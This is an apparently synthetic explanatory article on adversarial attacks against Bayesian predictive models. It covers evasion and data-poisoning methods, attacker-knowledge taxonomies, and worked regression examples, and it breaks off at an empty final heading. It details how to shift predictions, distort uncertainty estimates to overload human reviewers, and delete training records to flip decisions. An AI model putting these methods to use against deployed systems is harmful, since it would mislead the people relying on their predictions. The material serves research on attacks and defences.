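# White-box and gray-box attacks on Bayesian predictive models

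## What is a Bayesian predictive model, and what does it mean to attack one?

A Bayesian predictive model predicts an unknown outcome by averaging over many plausible values of its parameters instead of using one best value. It weights each value by its probability, given the data and some starting assumptions. The output is a probability distribution for the outcome, which gives users both a prediction and a measure of how far to trust it. That measure is a large part of the appeal in fields like healthcare and finance, where a confident mistake can do harm.

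Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate manipulation of models that learn from data. Researchers have mostly worked on models with one fixed set of parameters, and much less on Bayesian models. They classify attackers partly by their knowledge of the model. A white-box attacker knows all of it, while a gray-box attacker knows some of it and has to guess the rest.

### From prior to prediction

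The defender is whoever fits the model and relies on its predictions, whether a person or an automated system. Before seeing any data, the defender chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over the model's parameters. The defender also chooses a likelihood, a formula for how probable the observed data would be if the parameters had a particular value. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution of the parameters once the data are in:

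p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / Z

Here θ stands for the parameters, D for the training data, p(θ) for the prior and p(D | θ) for the likelihood. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) use a regression small enough to work through by hand. They generate 1,000 records, each with two inputs x₀ and x₁ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The outcome is y = β₀x₀ + β₁x₁ plus normal noise with variance σ² = 1, and the true coefficients are β₀ = −1 and β₁ = 2. The defender knows the noise variance but not the coefficients. The defender gives each coefficient a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1 and fits the model to 70% of the records.

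With a normal prior and normal noise, the posterior for the coefficients is also normal, and it has an exact formula:

Λ_n = Λ_0 + XᵀX/σ²

μ_n = Λ_n⁻¹(Λ_0μ_0 + XᵀY/σ²)

X is the table of training inputs, with one row per record, and Y is the column of training outcomes. The prior has mean μ_0, here (0, 0), and precision Λ_0, here the identity matrix. Precision is the inverse of covariance, so a large precision means a narrow distribution. The posterior has mean μ_n and precision Λ_n. (The main text of the paper calls Λ_n a covariance matrix, but the derivation in its supplement makes it the inverse of one, and the variance formula below only works that way.)

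With 700 training records, XᵀX is close to 700 times the identity matrix, so Λ_n is about 701 times the identity. The prior contributes about 1 part in 701 of Λ_n. The posterior for each coefficient is centred near the true value, with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

The defender cares about outcomes more than coefficients, and so needs the posterior predictive distribution, the distribution of y for a new input x:

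p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Murray (2018) sets out this integral for linear regression in a set of course notes: the first factor is a normal distribution around the regression line for known coefficients, and the second is the normal posterior. The answer follows without much calculus. The new outcome is xᵀβ plus noise. Under the posterior, xᵀβ has mean xᵀμ_n and variance xᵀΛ_n⁻¹x, and the independent noise adds σ². So the predictive distribution is normal, with

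mean x·μ_n and variance xᵀΛ_n⁻¹x + σ².

For the input x = (1, 1) the mean is about 1 and the variance about 1.003.

### When the posterior has no formula

*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) points out that the posterior can be computed exactly only for the simplest models. The usual example of a model for which it can't is a Bayesian neural network, which puts a prior on every weight. Defenders of such models have two main options.

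Markov chain Monte Carlo produces a long sequence of parameter values whose distribution approaches the posterior. The defender keeps a few hundred or a few thousand of these values and averages their predictions. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) describes one version, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, as the gold standard for Bayesian neural networks, though it is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand parameters.

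Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The defender picks a simple family of distributions, for example an independent normal distribution for each weight, and searches for the member closest to the posterior, usually as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This scales to large networks, but the family may not contain anything very close to the true posterior. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) rates Markov chain Monte Carlo as more faithful but more computationally intensive, and notes that approximations requiring little computation often differ substantially from a careful Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run.

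Most attacks on inputs need a gradient, which lists how fast some output of the model changes as each input changes. In the regression above, the gradient of the predictive mean is μ_n at every x. In a Bayesian neural network, the predictive mean is an integral with no closed form, and its gradient has no closed form either. The attacker has to estimate the gradient by drawing parameter values from the posterior, computing what each contributes to the gradient, and averaging. This estimate is noisy, and reducing the noise takes more samples and more computing time.

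The defender's predictions come from an approximation to the posterior, so the attacker has to target that approximation. Two defenders with the same prior and data can therefore present different targets if one uses sampling and the other uses variational inference.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The variance formula for the regression has two terms, which behave differently under attack. The term xᵀΛ_n⁻¹x is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having limited data. It is small near the training inputs and grows as x moves away from them. The term σ² is aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the outcome. It would remain even if the defender knew the coefficients exactly, and in this model it is the same for every x.

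To raise the predictive variance to 4 when the model has 700 training records, an attacker would have to move x about 46 units from the origin, while a typical input lies about 1.4 units away. With only ten training records, Λ_n averages roughly 11 times the identity, though it varies a good deal between samples, and a distance of about 5.7 is enough. This is why Arce and colleagues cut the dataset to ten records when they test attacks on uncertainty in this regression.

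They add that an attacker cannot influence aleatoric uncertainty by changing inputs. That is right for a regression with constant noise, but it does not carry over to classifiers. Feng and colleagues measure a classifier's total uncertainty by the entropy of its averaged prediction, where entropy is a number that is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely. They split it as follows:

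total uncertainty = average entropy of the individual predictions + mutual information between the label and the parameters

The average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information, which measures how much predictions differ across plausible parameter values, is the epistemic part. Both depend on the input x. For example, every plausible network can give the same uncertain prediction for a handwritten digit halfway between a 3 and an 8. An attacker who moves an image towards such a point raises the aleatoric part directly.

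### Evasion, poisoning and the attack budget

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by when they happen. A poisoning attack happens during training and changes the data the model learns from. An evasion attack happens after training and changes an input so that the model gives the output the attacker wants. Evasion is the older concern in practice. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, trace the research back to 2004 work on spam filters, which a sender could fool with a few well-chosen changes to an email's wording. Arce and colleagues give a Bayesian example, in which a winery reports slightly altered chemical measurements to a rating agency whose model predicts the wine's quality.

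In the regression, evasion changes x but not μ_n or Λ_n, so it affects one prediction at a time. Poisoning changes μ_n and Λ_n, which affects every prediction the defender makes afterwards.

Researchers give the attacker a budget because, with no limit on the changes, the attacker's problem would be trivial and the defender would probably notice. For poisoning, the budget can be a number of records. Naveiro and colleagues let the attacker delete records or add copies of existing ones, and cap the total number of deletions and extra copies at B. For evasion, the budget is a distance ε, so the altered input x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The changes this permits depend on the norm used to measure distance.

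- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input. With ε = 0.5, the attacker of the two-input regression can move both inputs by 0.5.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. Moving both inputs equally, the attacker gets about 0.35 for each.
- The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes. The attacker can move both inputs by 0.25, or spend everything on one of them. Attacks under this norm tend to alter only a few inputs.
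- The L0 norm counts how many inputs change and ignores by how much.

Budgets are comparable only under the same norm and on the same scale. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel handwritten digit image by 0.1 stays within an L∞ budget of 0.1, but the change has an L2 length of 2.8.

### Two gradient attacks on an ordinary model

Standard evasion attacks were designed for models with a single known set of parameters θ. They start from a loss L(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong the model's output for x is when the true answer is y. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss, whereas the attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to increase it.

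Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed doing this in one step. Their fast gradient sign method computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Every input moves by the full ε, up or down, according to the sign of its slope. If the loss were a straight-line function of x, this would be the best possible attack under an L∞ budget.

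Tiny changes to the inputs can do a lot of damage because their effects add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε in the direction that raises the output shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs. For logistic regression, a simple classifier, the fast gradient sign method is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and with ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read digits altered by that much.

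In a neural network the slope changes along the way, so one big step can miss. Projected gradient descent takes many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. It runs like this:

1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Take a step of size α that increases the loss. Under an L∞ budget the step follows the sign of the gradient, and under an L2 budget it follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length 1.
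4. If the new point breaks the budget, project it back to the nearest allowed point. For L∞ this means clipping each input to within ε of its original value, and for L2 it means shortening the total change to length ε.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the final point.

The fast gradient sign method is the special case of one step with α = ε. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a typical modern setting, which takes 20 steps of size ε/4 from several random starts and keeps the worst result for each image.

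This attack is not guaranteed to find the most damaging input, and the case for it is empirical. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conceded that isolated, much worse points could still exist. Researchers have since improved on the fixed step size, and *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) treats AutoAttack, a standard bundle of several attacks, as the stronger test.

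An attack on a regression model needs a more specific goal than making the prediction wrong, because a predicted number can be wrong by any amount, whereas a classifier has a boundary to cross. The attacker therefore usually picks a target value and minimises the prediction's distance from it, using the same loop with the direction of the step reversed.

### What a Bayesian target adds

An attacker can run either method on a Bayesian model by replacing the single model's output with the posterior average. The attacker can also target any other feature of the predictive distribution. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes this wider choice of targets as a larger attack surface.

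Suppose the user of the regression orders an inspection whenever the probability that y exceeds 3 is above 10%. At x = (1, 1), the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1, so the probability is about 2%. If an attacker could raise the variance to 4 without changing the mean, the probability would rise to about 16% and the user would order an inspection. Someone checking only the point prediction would see no change.

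Many systems also use uncertainty to decide which predictions to accept. In selective prediction, the model answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold, and otherwise the case is passed on, perhaps to a person. An attacker can raise the uncertainty on inputs the model handles well, so that the system rejects them and human reviewers are overloaded. The attacker can also lower it on inputs unlike the model's training data, so that the system accepts bad answers.

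Attacks can also target the uncertainty estimates of non-Bayesian models. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) attacked several methods of estimating uncertainty, including the confidence scores of ordinary neural networks. The attacks made the networks more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, without lowering accuracy. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) likewise considers an attacker who wants to distort the uncertainty whether or not the prediction is correct.

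A Bayesian model differs from a non-Bayesian one in where its uncertainty comes from. In the regression, a formula gives the uncertainty at any input x from the prior, the training inputs and the noise variance. An attacker who has all three can therefore calculate in advance which inputs will give low uncertainty and which will give high uncertainty.

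## What exactly does an attacker know who knows the prior and the posterior?

Researchers who study white-box attacks on Bayesian models have to say what "full knowledge" covers, and their lists differ.

Arce and colleagues, who attack inputs, give the attacker the predictive model, its prior and its posterior, but not the training data. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) attack the training data, and their white-box attacker knows the data and the form of the statistical model. For Naveiro and colleagues, the attacker knows the data, the prior and the likelihood. An attacker who wants to change a decision also knows the defender's utility function, which gives the value of each possible action under each possible state of the world.

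These lists differ less than they seem to. Carreau and colleagues don't name the prior, but they call an attack with a guessed prior gray-box, so the "form" of the model must include the prior. Naveiro and colleagues can leave out the posterior because their attacker can compute it. Arce and colleagues can leave out the data, and could also have left out the prior, because an attacker who has the posterior needs neither to attack an input.

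### What follows from what

An attacker's knowledge of a Bayesian model has seven parts:

- the inputs the model uses, and how the defender scales them
- the likelihood, which for a neural network includes the architecture
- the prior
- the training data
- the posterior
- the inference method, for example Markov chain Monte Carlo or a particular variational family
- the utility function, if the defender uses the predictions to choose an action

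The prior, the likelihood and the data together determine the exact posterior. For the regression, an attacker can compute it with a few lines of matrix algebra. For a Bayesian neural network, the attacker has to repeat the defender's inference, which takes about as much computation as the defender used.

The attacker's approximation of the posterior may still differ from the defender's. If the defender runs a long Markov chain, the attacker's own chain will give different draws from nearly the same distribution, which has little effect on the attack. If the defender uses variational inference, the attacker also needs to know the variational family. Even then, two optimisation runs on the same network can settle on different approximations. Naveiro and colleagues avoid most of this problem by assuming that the defender uses Markov chain Monte Carlo.

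Recovering the prior and the data from the posterior is much harder. In the regression, the posterior precision is Λ_n = Λ_0 + XᵀX/σ², which is about 701 times the identity matrix for a defender with 700 records and a prior variance of 1. A defender with 600 records and a prior variance of 1/101 would get the same precision and, with a suitable prior mean, the same posterior, so someone who sees only the posterior can't tell the two defenders apart.

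Knowing the prior as well as the posterior helps the attacker only a little. The attacker can subtract the prior from the posterior to recover XᵀX and XᵀY, which contain five distinct numbers, while the training set contains 2,100 numbers. Many datasets share the same five numbers, so the attacker learns a summary of the data but not the individual records.

The prior is recoverable in principle if the attacker has the posterior, the likelihood and the data. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

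p(θ) ∝ p(θ | D) / p(D | θ)

In the regression this means subtracting XᵀX/σ² from Λ_n. The subtraction works well if the attacker has the exact posterior, but badly if the attacker has only draws from it. A precision estimated from S draws has a relative error of about √(2/S), and the prior contributes only 1 part in 701 of the precision, so the attacker would need about a million draws just to make the error as small as the prior's contribution.

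An attacker can't work out the utility function from the other parts. In one example from Naveiro and colleagues, a regulator decides whether to order radon removal for a house. Removal costs 2,000, and the expected health cost of doing nothing is 2,188 under the model, so the regulator orders it. An attacker deletes seven records from the survey data, which lowers the expected health cost to 1,976 and reverses the decision. If removal had cost 1,900, the same deletions would not have changed the decision. An attacker who knows the posterior perfectly but not the cost of removal therefore can't tell how many deletions are enough.

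The same holds for an attack on an input. In the regression example, the user orders an inspection when the probability that y exceeds 3 passes 10%. To trigger an inspection starting from x = (1, 1), an attacker has to raise the predictive mean from 1 to about 1.72, which requires an L2 change of about 0.32. If the user's threshold were 25%, the mean would have to reach about 2.32, and the change would be about 0.59.

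### What each kind of attack uses

For evasion, the attacker estimates a gradient by averaging over posterior draws. For each draw of the parameters, Arce and colleagues draw an outcome from the likelihood and differentiate the likelihood at those values. The prior and the training data affect the procedure only through the posterior.

The attacks by Arce and colleagues require outcomes sampled from the posterior predictive distribution, the parameter value behind each outcome, and a likelihood the attacker can differentiate. Arce and colleagues describe this as needing only sampling access to the posterior predictive distribution, which can mislead. A web service that returned random outcomes y for a submitted x would give sampling access in the ordinary sense, but that wouldn't be enough for these attacks.

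Poisoning asks for more, because the attacker has to predict a posterior that doesn't exist yet. Naveiro and colleagues give each record dᵢ a weight wᵢ, which is 0 if the attacker deletes the record, 1 if the attacker leaves it alone, and 2 or more if the attacker adds copies. The altered posterior is

p_w(θ | D) = p(θ) · p(d₁ | θ)^w₁ · … · p(dₙ | θ)^wₙ / Z(w)

The formula contains the prior and every record's likelihood, so an attacker who computes the altered posterior from scratch needs all of them.

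An attacker who has the posterior for the clean data can carry out some attacks without knowing the prior. Dividing that posterior by the likelihood of one record gives, up to a constant, the posterior without the record. In the regression, deleting a record with inputs xᵢ changes the precision from Λ_n to Λ_n − xᵢxᵢᵀ/σ², whatever the prior was. The simplest attack that Naveiro and colleagues test ranks the records once and changes the B most useful ones. It needs only draws from the clean posterior and the likelihood of each record. Their stronger attacks draw new samples from the posterior as the attack alters it, which in practice requires a sampler that includes the prior.

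The shortcut depends on timing, though. In their setting, the attacker intercepts the data before the defender fits the model, so the attacker must first compute the clean posterior, which requires the prior.

An attacker who adds new records to a model that the defender has already fitted needs to know even less. Bayes' rule can be applied one record at a time, so multiplying the current posterior by the new record's likelihood gives the updated posterior. If the defender computes the exact posterior, this attacker can predict the effect of a fake record exactly without knowing the prior or any of the old data. Poisoning therefore requires the prior and the data when the attacker deletes or copies records before the first fit, but not when the attacker adds records after a posterior has leaked.

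### Three hard cases

Suppose a defender's variational parameters leak but the training data do not. One of the models that Arce and colleagues attack is a classifier of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of ten neurons and about 8,000 weights and biases. The defender approximates the posterior with a normal distribution, so a leaked file would hold a mean for every weight, along with numbers describing the spread and the main correlations. Anyone with the file and the architecture can draw as many sets of weights as they like and attack the same approximation the defender uses. Someone with the prior and the data but not the file would have to redo the inference and might get a slightly different approximation.

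By Arce and colleagues' wording, the attacker who holds the leaked file does not count as white-box because they lack the prior. This makes no difference for evasion, but it matters for poisoning because the attacker can't delete or copy records they have never seen.

If the attacker has the data and the likelihood but not the prior, a wrong guess at the prior matters less when there is more data. In the regression with 700 records, an attacker who assumes a prior variance of 1/2 instead of 1 gets a posterior mean about 0.1% too short. With ten records, it is about 8% too short. A wrong guess can matter more in larger models such as neural networks, because the data may barely constrain some of the weights, and the posterior for those weights stays close to the prior.

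Carreau and colleagues tested a poisoning attack in which the attacker assumed the wrong prior. The defender predicted house prices from 404 records and used a horseshoe prior, which pulls most coefficients strongly towards zero. The attacker knew the records but assumed a much flatter prior, and could make 30 deletions or copies to push the coefficient for the number of rooms towards zero. The coefficient's posterior mean fell from 3.21 to 0.57. When the attacker used the correct prior, it fell to 0.74. The wrong prior didn't stop the attack, though this is one dataset with plenty of records for each coefficient.

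In the last case the attacker knows the posterior completely but not the random draws that the defender will use. Some defenders store a fixed set of draws from a Markov chain and average over it for every prediction. An attacker who obtains this set has the model in use and can treat it as an ordinary collection of networks. Other defenders, especially those using variational inference, draw new parameter values for each prediction, so even they don't know the values in advance.

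Fresh randomness of this kind is a weak defence. In the regression at x = (1, 1), if the defender averages over ten draws, the predictive mean varies with a standard deviation of about 0.017, while an evasion attack with an L2 budget of 0.3 moves it by about 0.67. The randomness would matter more for a neural network with a wide posterior, on inputs near the boundary between two classes.

The attacker's best response is to optimise the attack for the average over all possible draws. Arce and colleagues do this by taking new draws at every step, so the final input isn't tuned to one sample. NIST lists a similar idea for images, expectation over transformation, in which the attacker optimises over a distribution of unpredictable changes in angle or viewpoint. An attacker who can do this should count as white-box, because the draws they don't know are chance events rather than hidden facts about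 the model.

The table compares these cases with three others. Every attacker in the table also knows the inputs and the likelihood, except the one with only query access.

| What the attacker has | Evasion | Poisoning | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and data | Possible after computing the posterior; may miss the defender's exact approximation | Possible | White-box |
| Leaked variational parameters, no data or prior | Possible, against the approximation in use | Can estimate the effect of added records; can't choose records to delete or copy | Disputed |
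| Data, no prior | Possible with a guessed prior; the error shrinks as data accumulate | Possible with a guessed prior | Gray-box |
| Posterior, but not the draws used for a prediction | Possible on average; single predictions vary | Draws make no difference; existing records still needed | White-box |
| Everything except the utility function | Can shift predictions but not aim reliably at a decision | Can shift the posterior but not aim reliably at a decision | White-box unless the target is a decision |
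| Query access only | Possible by trial and error or through a surrogate | Has to guess at the data, prior and likelihood | Black-box |

### How others divide up knowledge

The general literature on adversarial machine learning had lists of what an attacker might know before anyone applied them to Bayesian models. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) lists five components, beginning with "the training set (or part of it)". Biggio and Roli's white-box attacker knows all four components on their list: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm with the objective it minimises, and the trained parameters together with the hyperparameters.

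The scheme does not list the prior separately, but its existing entries can cover it. Most non-Bayesian training minimises a loss plus a penalty on large parameters, and this penalty corresponds to the prior. Arce and colleagues note that the correspondence is exact when the prior has mean zero and precision c times the identity. The most probable coefficients are then those of ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients with strength c. So the form of the prior belongs with the learning algorithm, and its strength is a hyperparameter. The posterior corresponds to the trained parameters.

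The white-box attacker in Arce and colleagues' paper knows everything on Biggio and Roli's list except the data. The attacker in Naveiro and colleagues' paper knows the data, the features and the algorithm, and can work out the rest.

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, is inconsistent about what a white-box attacker knows. Its general definition requires full knowledge of the system, including the training data, architecture and hyperparameters, and it gives someone who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data as an example of a gray-box attacker. Yet its section on white-box evasion requires only the architecture and parameters. Someone with leaked variational parameters is therefore gray-box under the general definition but white-box under the evasion definition.

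The definition for evasion is more useful here because, under it, an attacker is white-box if they have everything the particular attack requires, even if they lack other information. To be white-box, an evasion attacker must be able to sample from the posterior that the defender actually uses and differentiate the likelihood. A poisoning attacker must also be able to work out what the posterior will be after a change to the data.

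### The many meanings of gray-box

Gray-box has many more competing definitions than white-box. NIST uses the term for everything between white-box and black-box. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) applies it to any attacker with "some level of knowledge" of the model. Neither definition specifies which facts the attacker knows.

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses "gray-box" for an attacker who may know the features, architecture, parameters and training data, and is ignorant only of the defence added on top. That is a sensible assumption for testing a defence, but an attacker who knew this much about an undefended Bayesian model would be white-box under every other definition here.

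*Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) defines a gray-box attacker as having partial knowledge of the features and the learning algorithm, but no knowledge of the hyperparameters or training data. Its attack doesn't quite fit this definition, because it needs at least the average value of each feature in the defender's dataset, which is information about the training data.

Biggio and Roli define gray-box attacks more precisely. In their usual case, the attacker knows the features and the type of algorithm but not the data or the trained parameters. The attacker collects similar data, perhaps labels it with the defender's model, and trains a surrogate on it. Biggio and Roli call this an attack with surrogate data. They call it an attack with a surrogate learner when the attacker doesn't know the type of algorithm either, or finds the real model too hard to optimise against.

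Even these labels vary between papers. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) uses "surrogate learner" for an attacker who has the training data, for example because they are public, and lacks only the algorithm. Having the real data makes a large difference when the target is a Bayesian model, because the attacker then has to guess only the likelihood and the prior.

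The safest practice is to state which part of this knowledge the attacker lacks. Arce and colleagues do so in four tests on their wine-quality network. In one, the attacker doesn't know the architecture, and in another, the attacker has only a third of the training data. In the other two, the attacker knows only seven of the eleven inputs, either the seven most predictive or the seven least predictive. In a separate test on the small regression, the attacker has neither the true prior nor the original data, but gets a fresh dataset generated by the same process and assumes a prior variance of 1/2 instead of 1.

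None of the five tests withholds only the prior from the attacker, so they can't show how much keeping the prior secret helps the defender. The house-price experiment by Carreau and colleagues does isolate the prior, but it tests a poisoning attack.

### Where black-box access begins

A black-box attacker starts with little or no knowledge of the model and learns about it by sending queries. NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, in which the model returns confidence scores, from decision-based attacks, in which it returns only a label. With scores, the attacker can estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly and observing how the scores change. A simple estimate for a 784-pixel image would take 785 queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel. According to NIST, recent methods can often fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries in total. A white-box attacker needs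 no queries, so the defender has no unusual traffic to notice.

Biggio and Roli call this setting "zero knowledge", but they point out that the attacker always knows what the model is for, and usually what sort of inputs it uses. Their example is a malware detector that monitors what a program does when it runs. An attacker who adds code that never executes will have no effect on it, however many queries they send. To evade the detector, the attacker has to know, or find out, that it relies on the program's behaviour.

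Query access can turn into white-box knowledge very quickly if the model is simple. Suppose an attacker knows that the defender uses the two-input linear regression with no intercept, and can ask for the predictive mean and variance at any x. Four queries are enough:

1. At (0, 0) the variance is σ².
2. At (1, 0) the mean is the first entry of μ_n, and the variance minus σ² is the first diagonal entry of Λ_n⁻¹.
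3. At (0, 1) the attacker gets the second entry of each in the same way.
4. At (1, 1) the variance gives the remaining off-diagonal entry.

The attacker now has the whole posterior and can carry out any evasion attack that a white-box attacker could. They still can't separate the prior from the data, so they can't carry out a poisoning attack by deletion. A defender who reported only rounded means, with no variances, would reveal much less.

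This attacker was never strictly black-box, since they knew the form of the likelihood. The example shows why it helps to distinguish knowledge from access, as NIST does by listing query access among an attacker's capabilities. An attacker is gray-box if they start with some of the seven parts and have to guess or estimate the others, whether or not they can query the model.

### The defender's prior and the attacker's belief

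When an attacker has to guess the defender's model, the guess introduces a second probability distribution that is easy to confuse with the prior. The defender's prior is a distribution over the model's parameters, such as a normal distribution with variance 1 for each regression coefficient. The attacker's belief is a distribution over what the defender's model might be. For example, an attacker might think there is a 70% chance that the defender chose a prior variance of 1 and a 30% chance that it was 1/2. Arce and colleagues write this belief as a set of weights on candidate models, which they call a "prior belief".

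The two distributions also change for different reasons. The defender updates the prior on training data to get the posterior, while the attacker updates the belief on what they learn about the defender, such as a leaked document or the model's answers to queries. A white-box attacker's belief puts all its probability on one model, however wide that model's own prior is.

To predict what the defender's model will do, the attacker has to calculate with the defender's prior, whatever the attacker believes about the parameters. This holds even if the attacker is certain that the true coefficients are −1 and 2 and considers the defender's prior foolish.

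The poisoning papers add one more distribution, the adversarial posterior. This is the target, the posterior that the attacker wants the defender to end up with. Despite its name, it doesn't describe anyone's beliefs.

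## How does a fully informed attacker shift a single prediction?

A white-box attacker can calculate what the defender's model will predict for any input, so changing one prediction comes down to searching for the right input. Arce and colleagues set up the search as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses a function g(x′, y) of the altered input and the unknown outcome, and a target G* for its average value. Among the inputs within the budget, the attacker looks for the one that minimises

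J(x′) = (G(x′) − G*)²

Here G(x′) is the expected value of g(x′, y) under the posterior predictive distribution at x′.

### What the attacker can aim at

The choice of g determines which feature of the prediction the attacker moves:

- With g = y, the attacker moves the predictive mean.
- With g equal to 1 when y exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, the attacker moves the probability that y exceeds 3. This suits someone who wants to trigger the inspection in the earlier example.
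- With g equal to the defender's utility for some action, the attacker moves the action's expected utility, and so can make a bad action look good.
- In classification, g can turn the class into a list with a 1 for that class and 0 for the others. The average of this list is the list of class probabilities. A target with all the probability on one class lets the attacker choose which mistake the model makes, while a target with equal probabilities makes the model look unsure.

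Arce and colleagues also mention quantiles. The attacker can control a quantile even though it isn't the average of any fixed g. For example, to put the 90% quantile at 3, the attacker sets g to 1 when y is at most 3 and 0 otherwise, then aims for an average of 0.9.

An attacker who only wants the highest possible prediction can choose a target far above any value the attack can reach, so the search will use the whole budget.

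### The regression, solved exactly

In the two-input regression, the predictive mean at x is x·μ_n, so changing the input by r shifts the mean by r·μ_n. For a change of a given L2 length, the shift is largest when r points along μ_n. The attacker can therefore move the mean by at most ε‖μ_n‖₂. If the target is within reach, the smallest change that hits it is

r = (G* − x·μ_n) μ_n / ‖μ_n‖₂²

If the target is out of reach, the attacker goes in the same direction until the budget runs out.

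Under an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker moves every input by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its coefficient. The largest possible shift in the prediction is ε‖μ_n‖₁, where ‖μ_n‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. When the attacker cannot reach the target within this budget, the attack is the same as the fast gradient sign method.

Suppose μ_n = (−1, 2), and the attacker wants to raise the mean from −0.5 to 3, a shift of 3.5. The budget this takes depends on the norm:

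| Norm | Largest shift for budget ε | Change to (x₀, x₁) | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | √5 ε, about 2.24ε | (−0.70, +1.40) | 3.5/√5, about 1.57 |
| L∞ | 3ε | (−1.17, +1.17) | about 1.17 |
| L1 | 2ε | (0, +1.75) | 1.75 |

Arce and colleagues report reaching this target with an L2 change of about 0.3, but under their own formula and stated coefficients, a change of that size can move the mean by only about 0.67.

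A change of 1.57 is larger than a typical input, so anyone who looked at the inputs would have a fair chance of noticing.

The attacker needs only μ_n for this calculation. The spread of the posterior doesn't affect it, so the predictions of a Bayesian regression and an ordinary regression with the same coefficients are equally easy to shift. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) proves the matching result for any linear regression, with an attacker who wants the largest possible error and has no particular target. The worst error is the original error plus ε times a norm of the coefficients, which is the L2 norm for an L2 budget and the L1 norm for an L∞ budget.

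The difference between these norms can matter a great deal when a model has many inputs. In one of their examples, the ordinary error of the best linear model falls towards zero as the number of inputs grows, while its error under an L∞ attack of fixed size grows without limit. This is partly because they hold the overall size of the input vector constant, so each input shrinks and a fixed change to it becomes relatively larger.

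A defender can also use the formula to work out which input changes to look for. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) suggests putting a probability distribution on the attacker's unknown target, which produces a distribution over the altered inputs. In the regression, a defender might expect the target to be about 3, with a standard deviation of 1. If the budget isn't a constraint, the length of the input change then averages about 1.57, with a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the change is always along the line of μ_n.

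### Finding the gradient when there is no formula

Against a Bayesian neural network, the attacker has to search step by step, using estimates of the gradient of J. The chain rule gives

∇J(x′) = 2 (G(x′) − G*) ∇G(x′)

All gradients here are with respect to the altered input. The attacker can estimate G(x′) by drawing parameters from the posterior, drawing an outcome for each, and averaging g. Estimating ∇G(x′) takes more work. Written out in full,

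G(x′) = ∫∫ g(x′, y) p(y | x′, θ) p(θ | D) dy dθ

The posterior p(θ | D) stays the same because the attacker leaves the training data alone. The altered input appears in g and in the likelihood, so the product rule gives

∇[g p(y | x′, θ)] = p(y | x′, θ) ∇g + g ∇p(y | x′, θ)

The attacker can estimate the part with ∇g by sampling, because it is weighted by the probability of each outcome. The part with ∇p has no such weight. To give it one, the attacker uses the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇log p = ∇p / p, which rearranges to ∇p = p ∇log p. Substituting this gives the main result, Proposition 1 in the paper by Arce and colleagues:

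∇G(x′) = E[∇g(x′, y) + g(x′, y) ∇log p(y | x′, θ)]

The expectation is over parameters drawn from the posterior and outcomes drawn from the likelihood. The ∇g term matters only if g depends directly on the input the attacker reports, for example if a winery pays tax on the alcohol content it declares.

We can check the gradient formula on the regression. With g = y, the ∇g term is zero and ∇log p is (y − x′·β)β/σ². For fixed coefficients β, y(y − x′·β) averages to σ², so g∇log p averages to β. Averaging β over the posterior then gives μ_n, which is the correct gradient.

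Proposition 1 requires that the attacker can swap the order of differentiation and integration. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) lists nearly the same conditions and notes that they usually hold for the smooth distributions common in machine learning. They can fail when the range of possible outcomes depends on the quantity being changed. Suppose an outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and x. Its mean is x/2, which has a slope of 1/2, but the formula gives a slope of −1/2, so an attacker who relied on it would move the input in the wrong direction.

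### How noisy the estimate is

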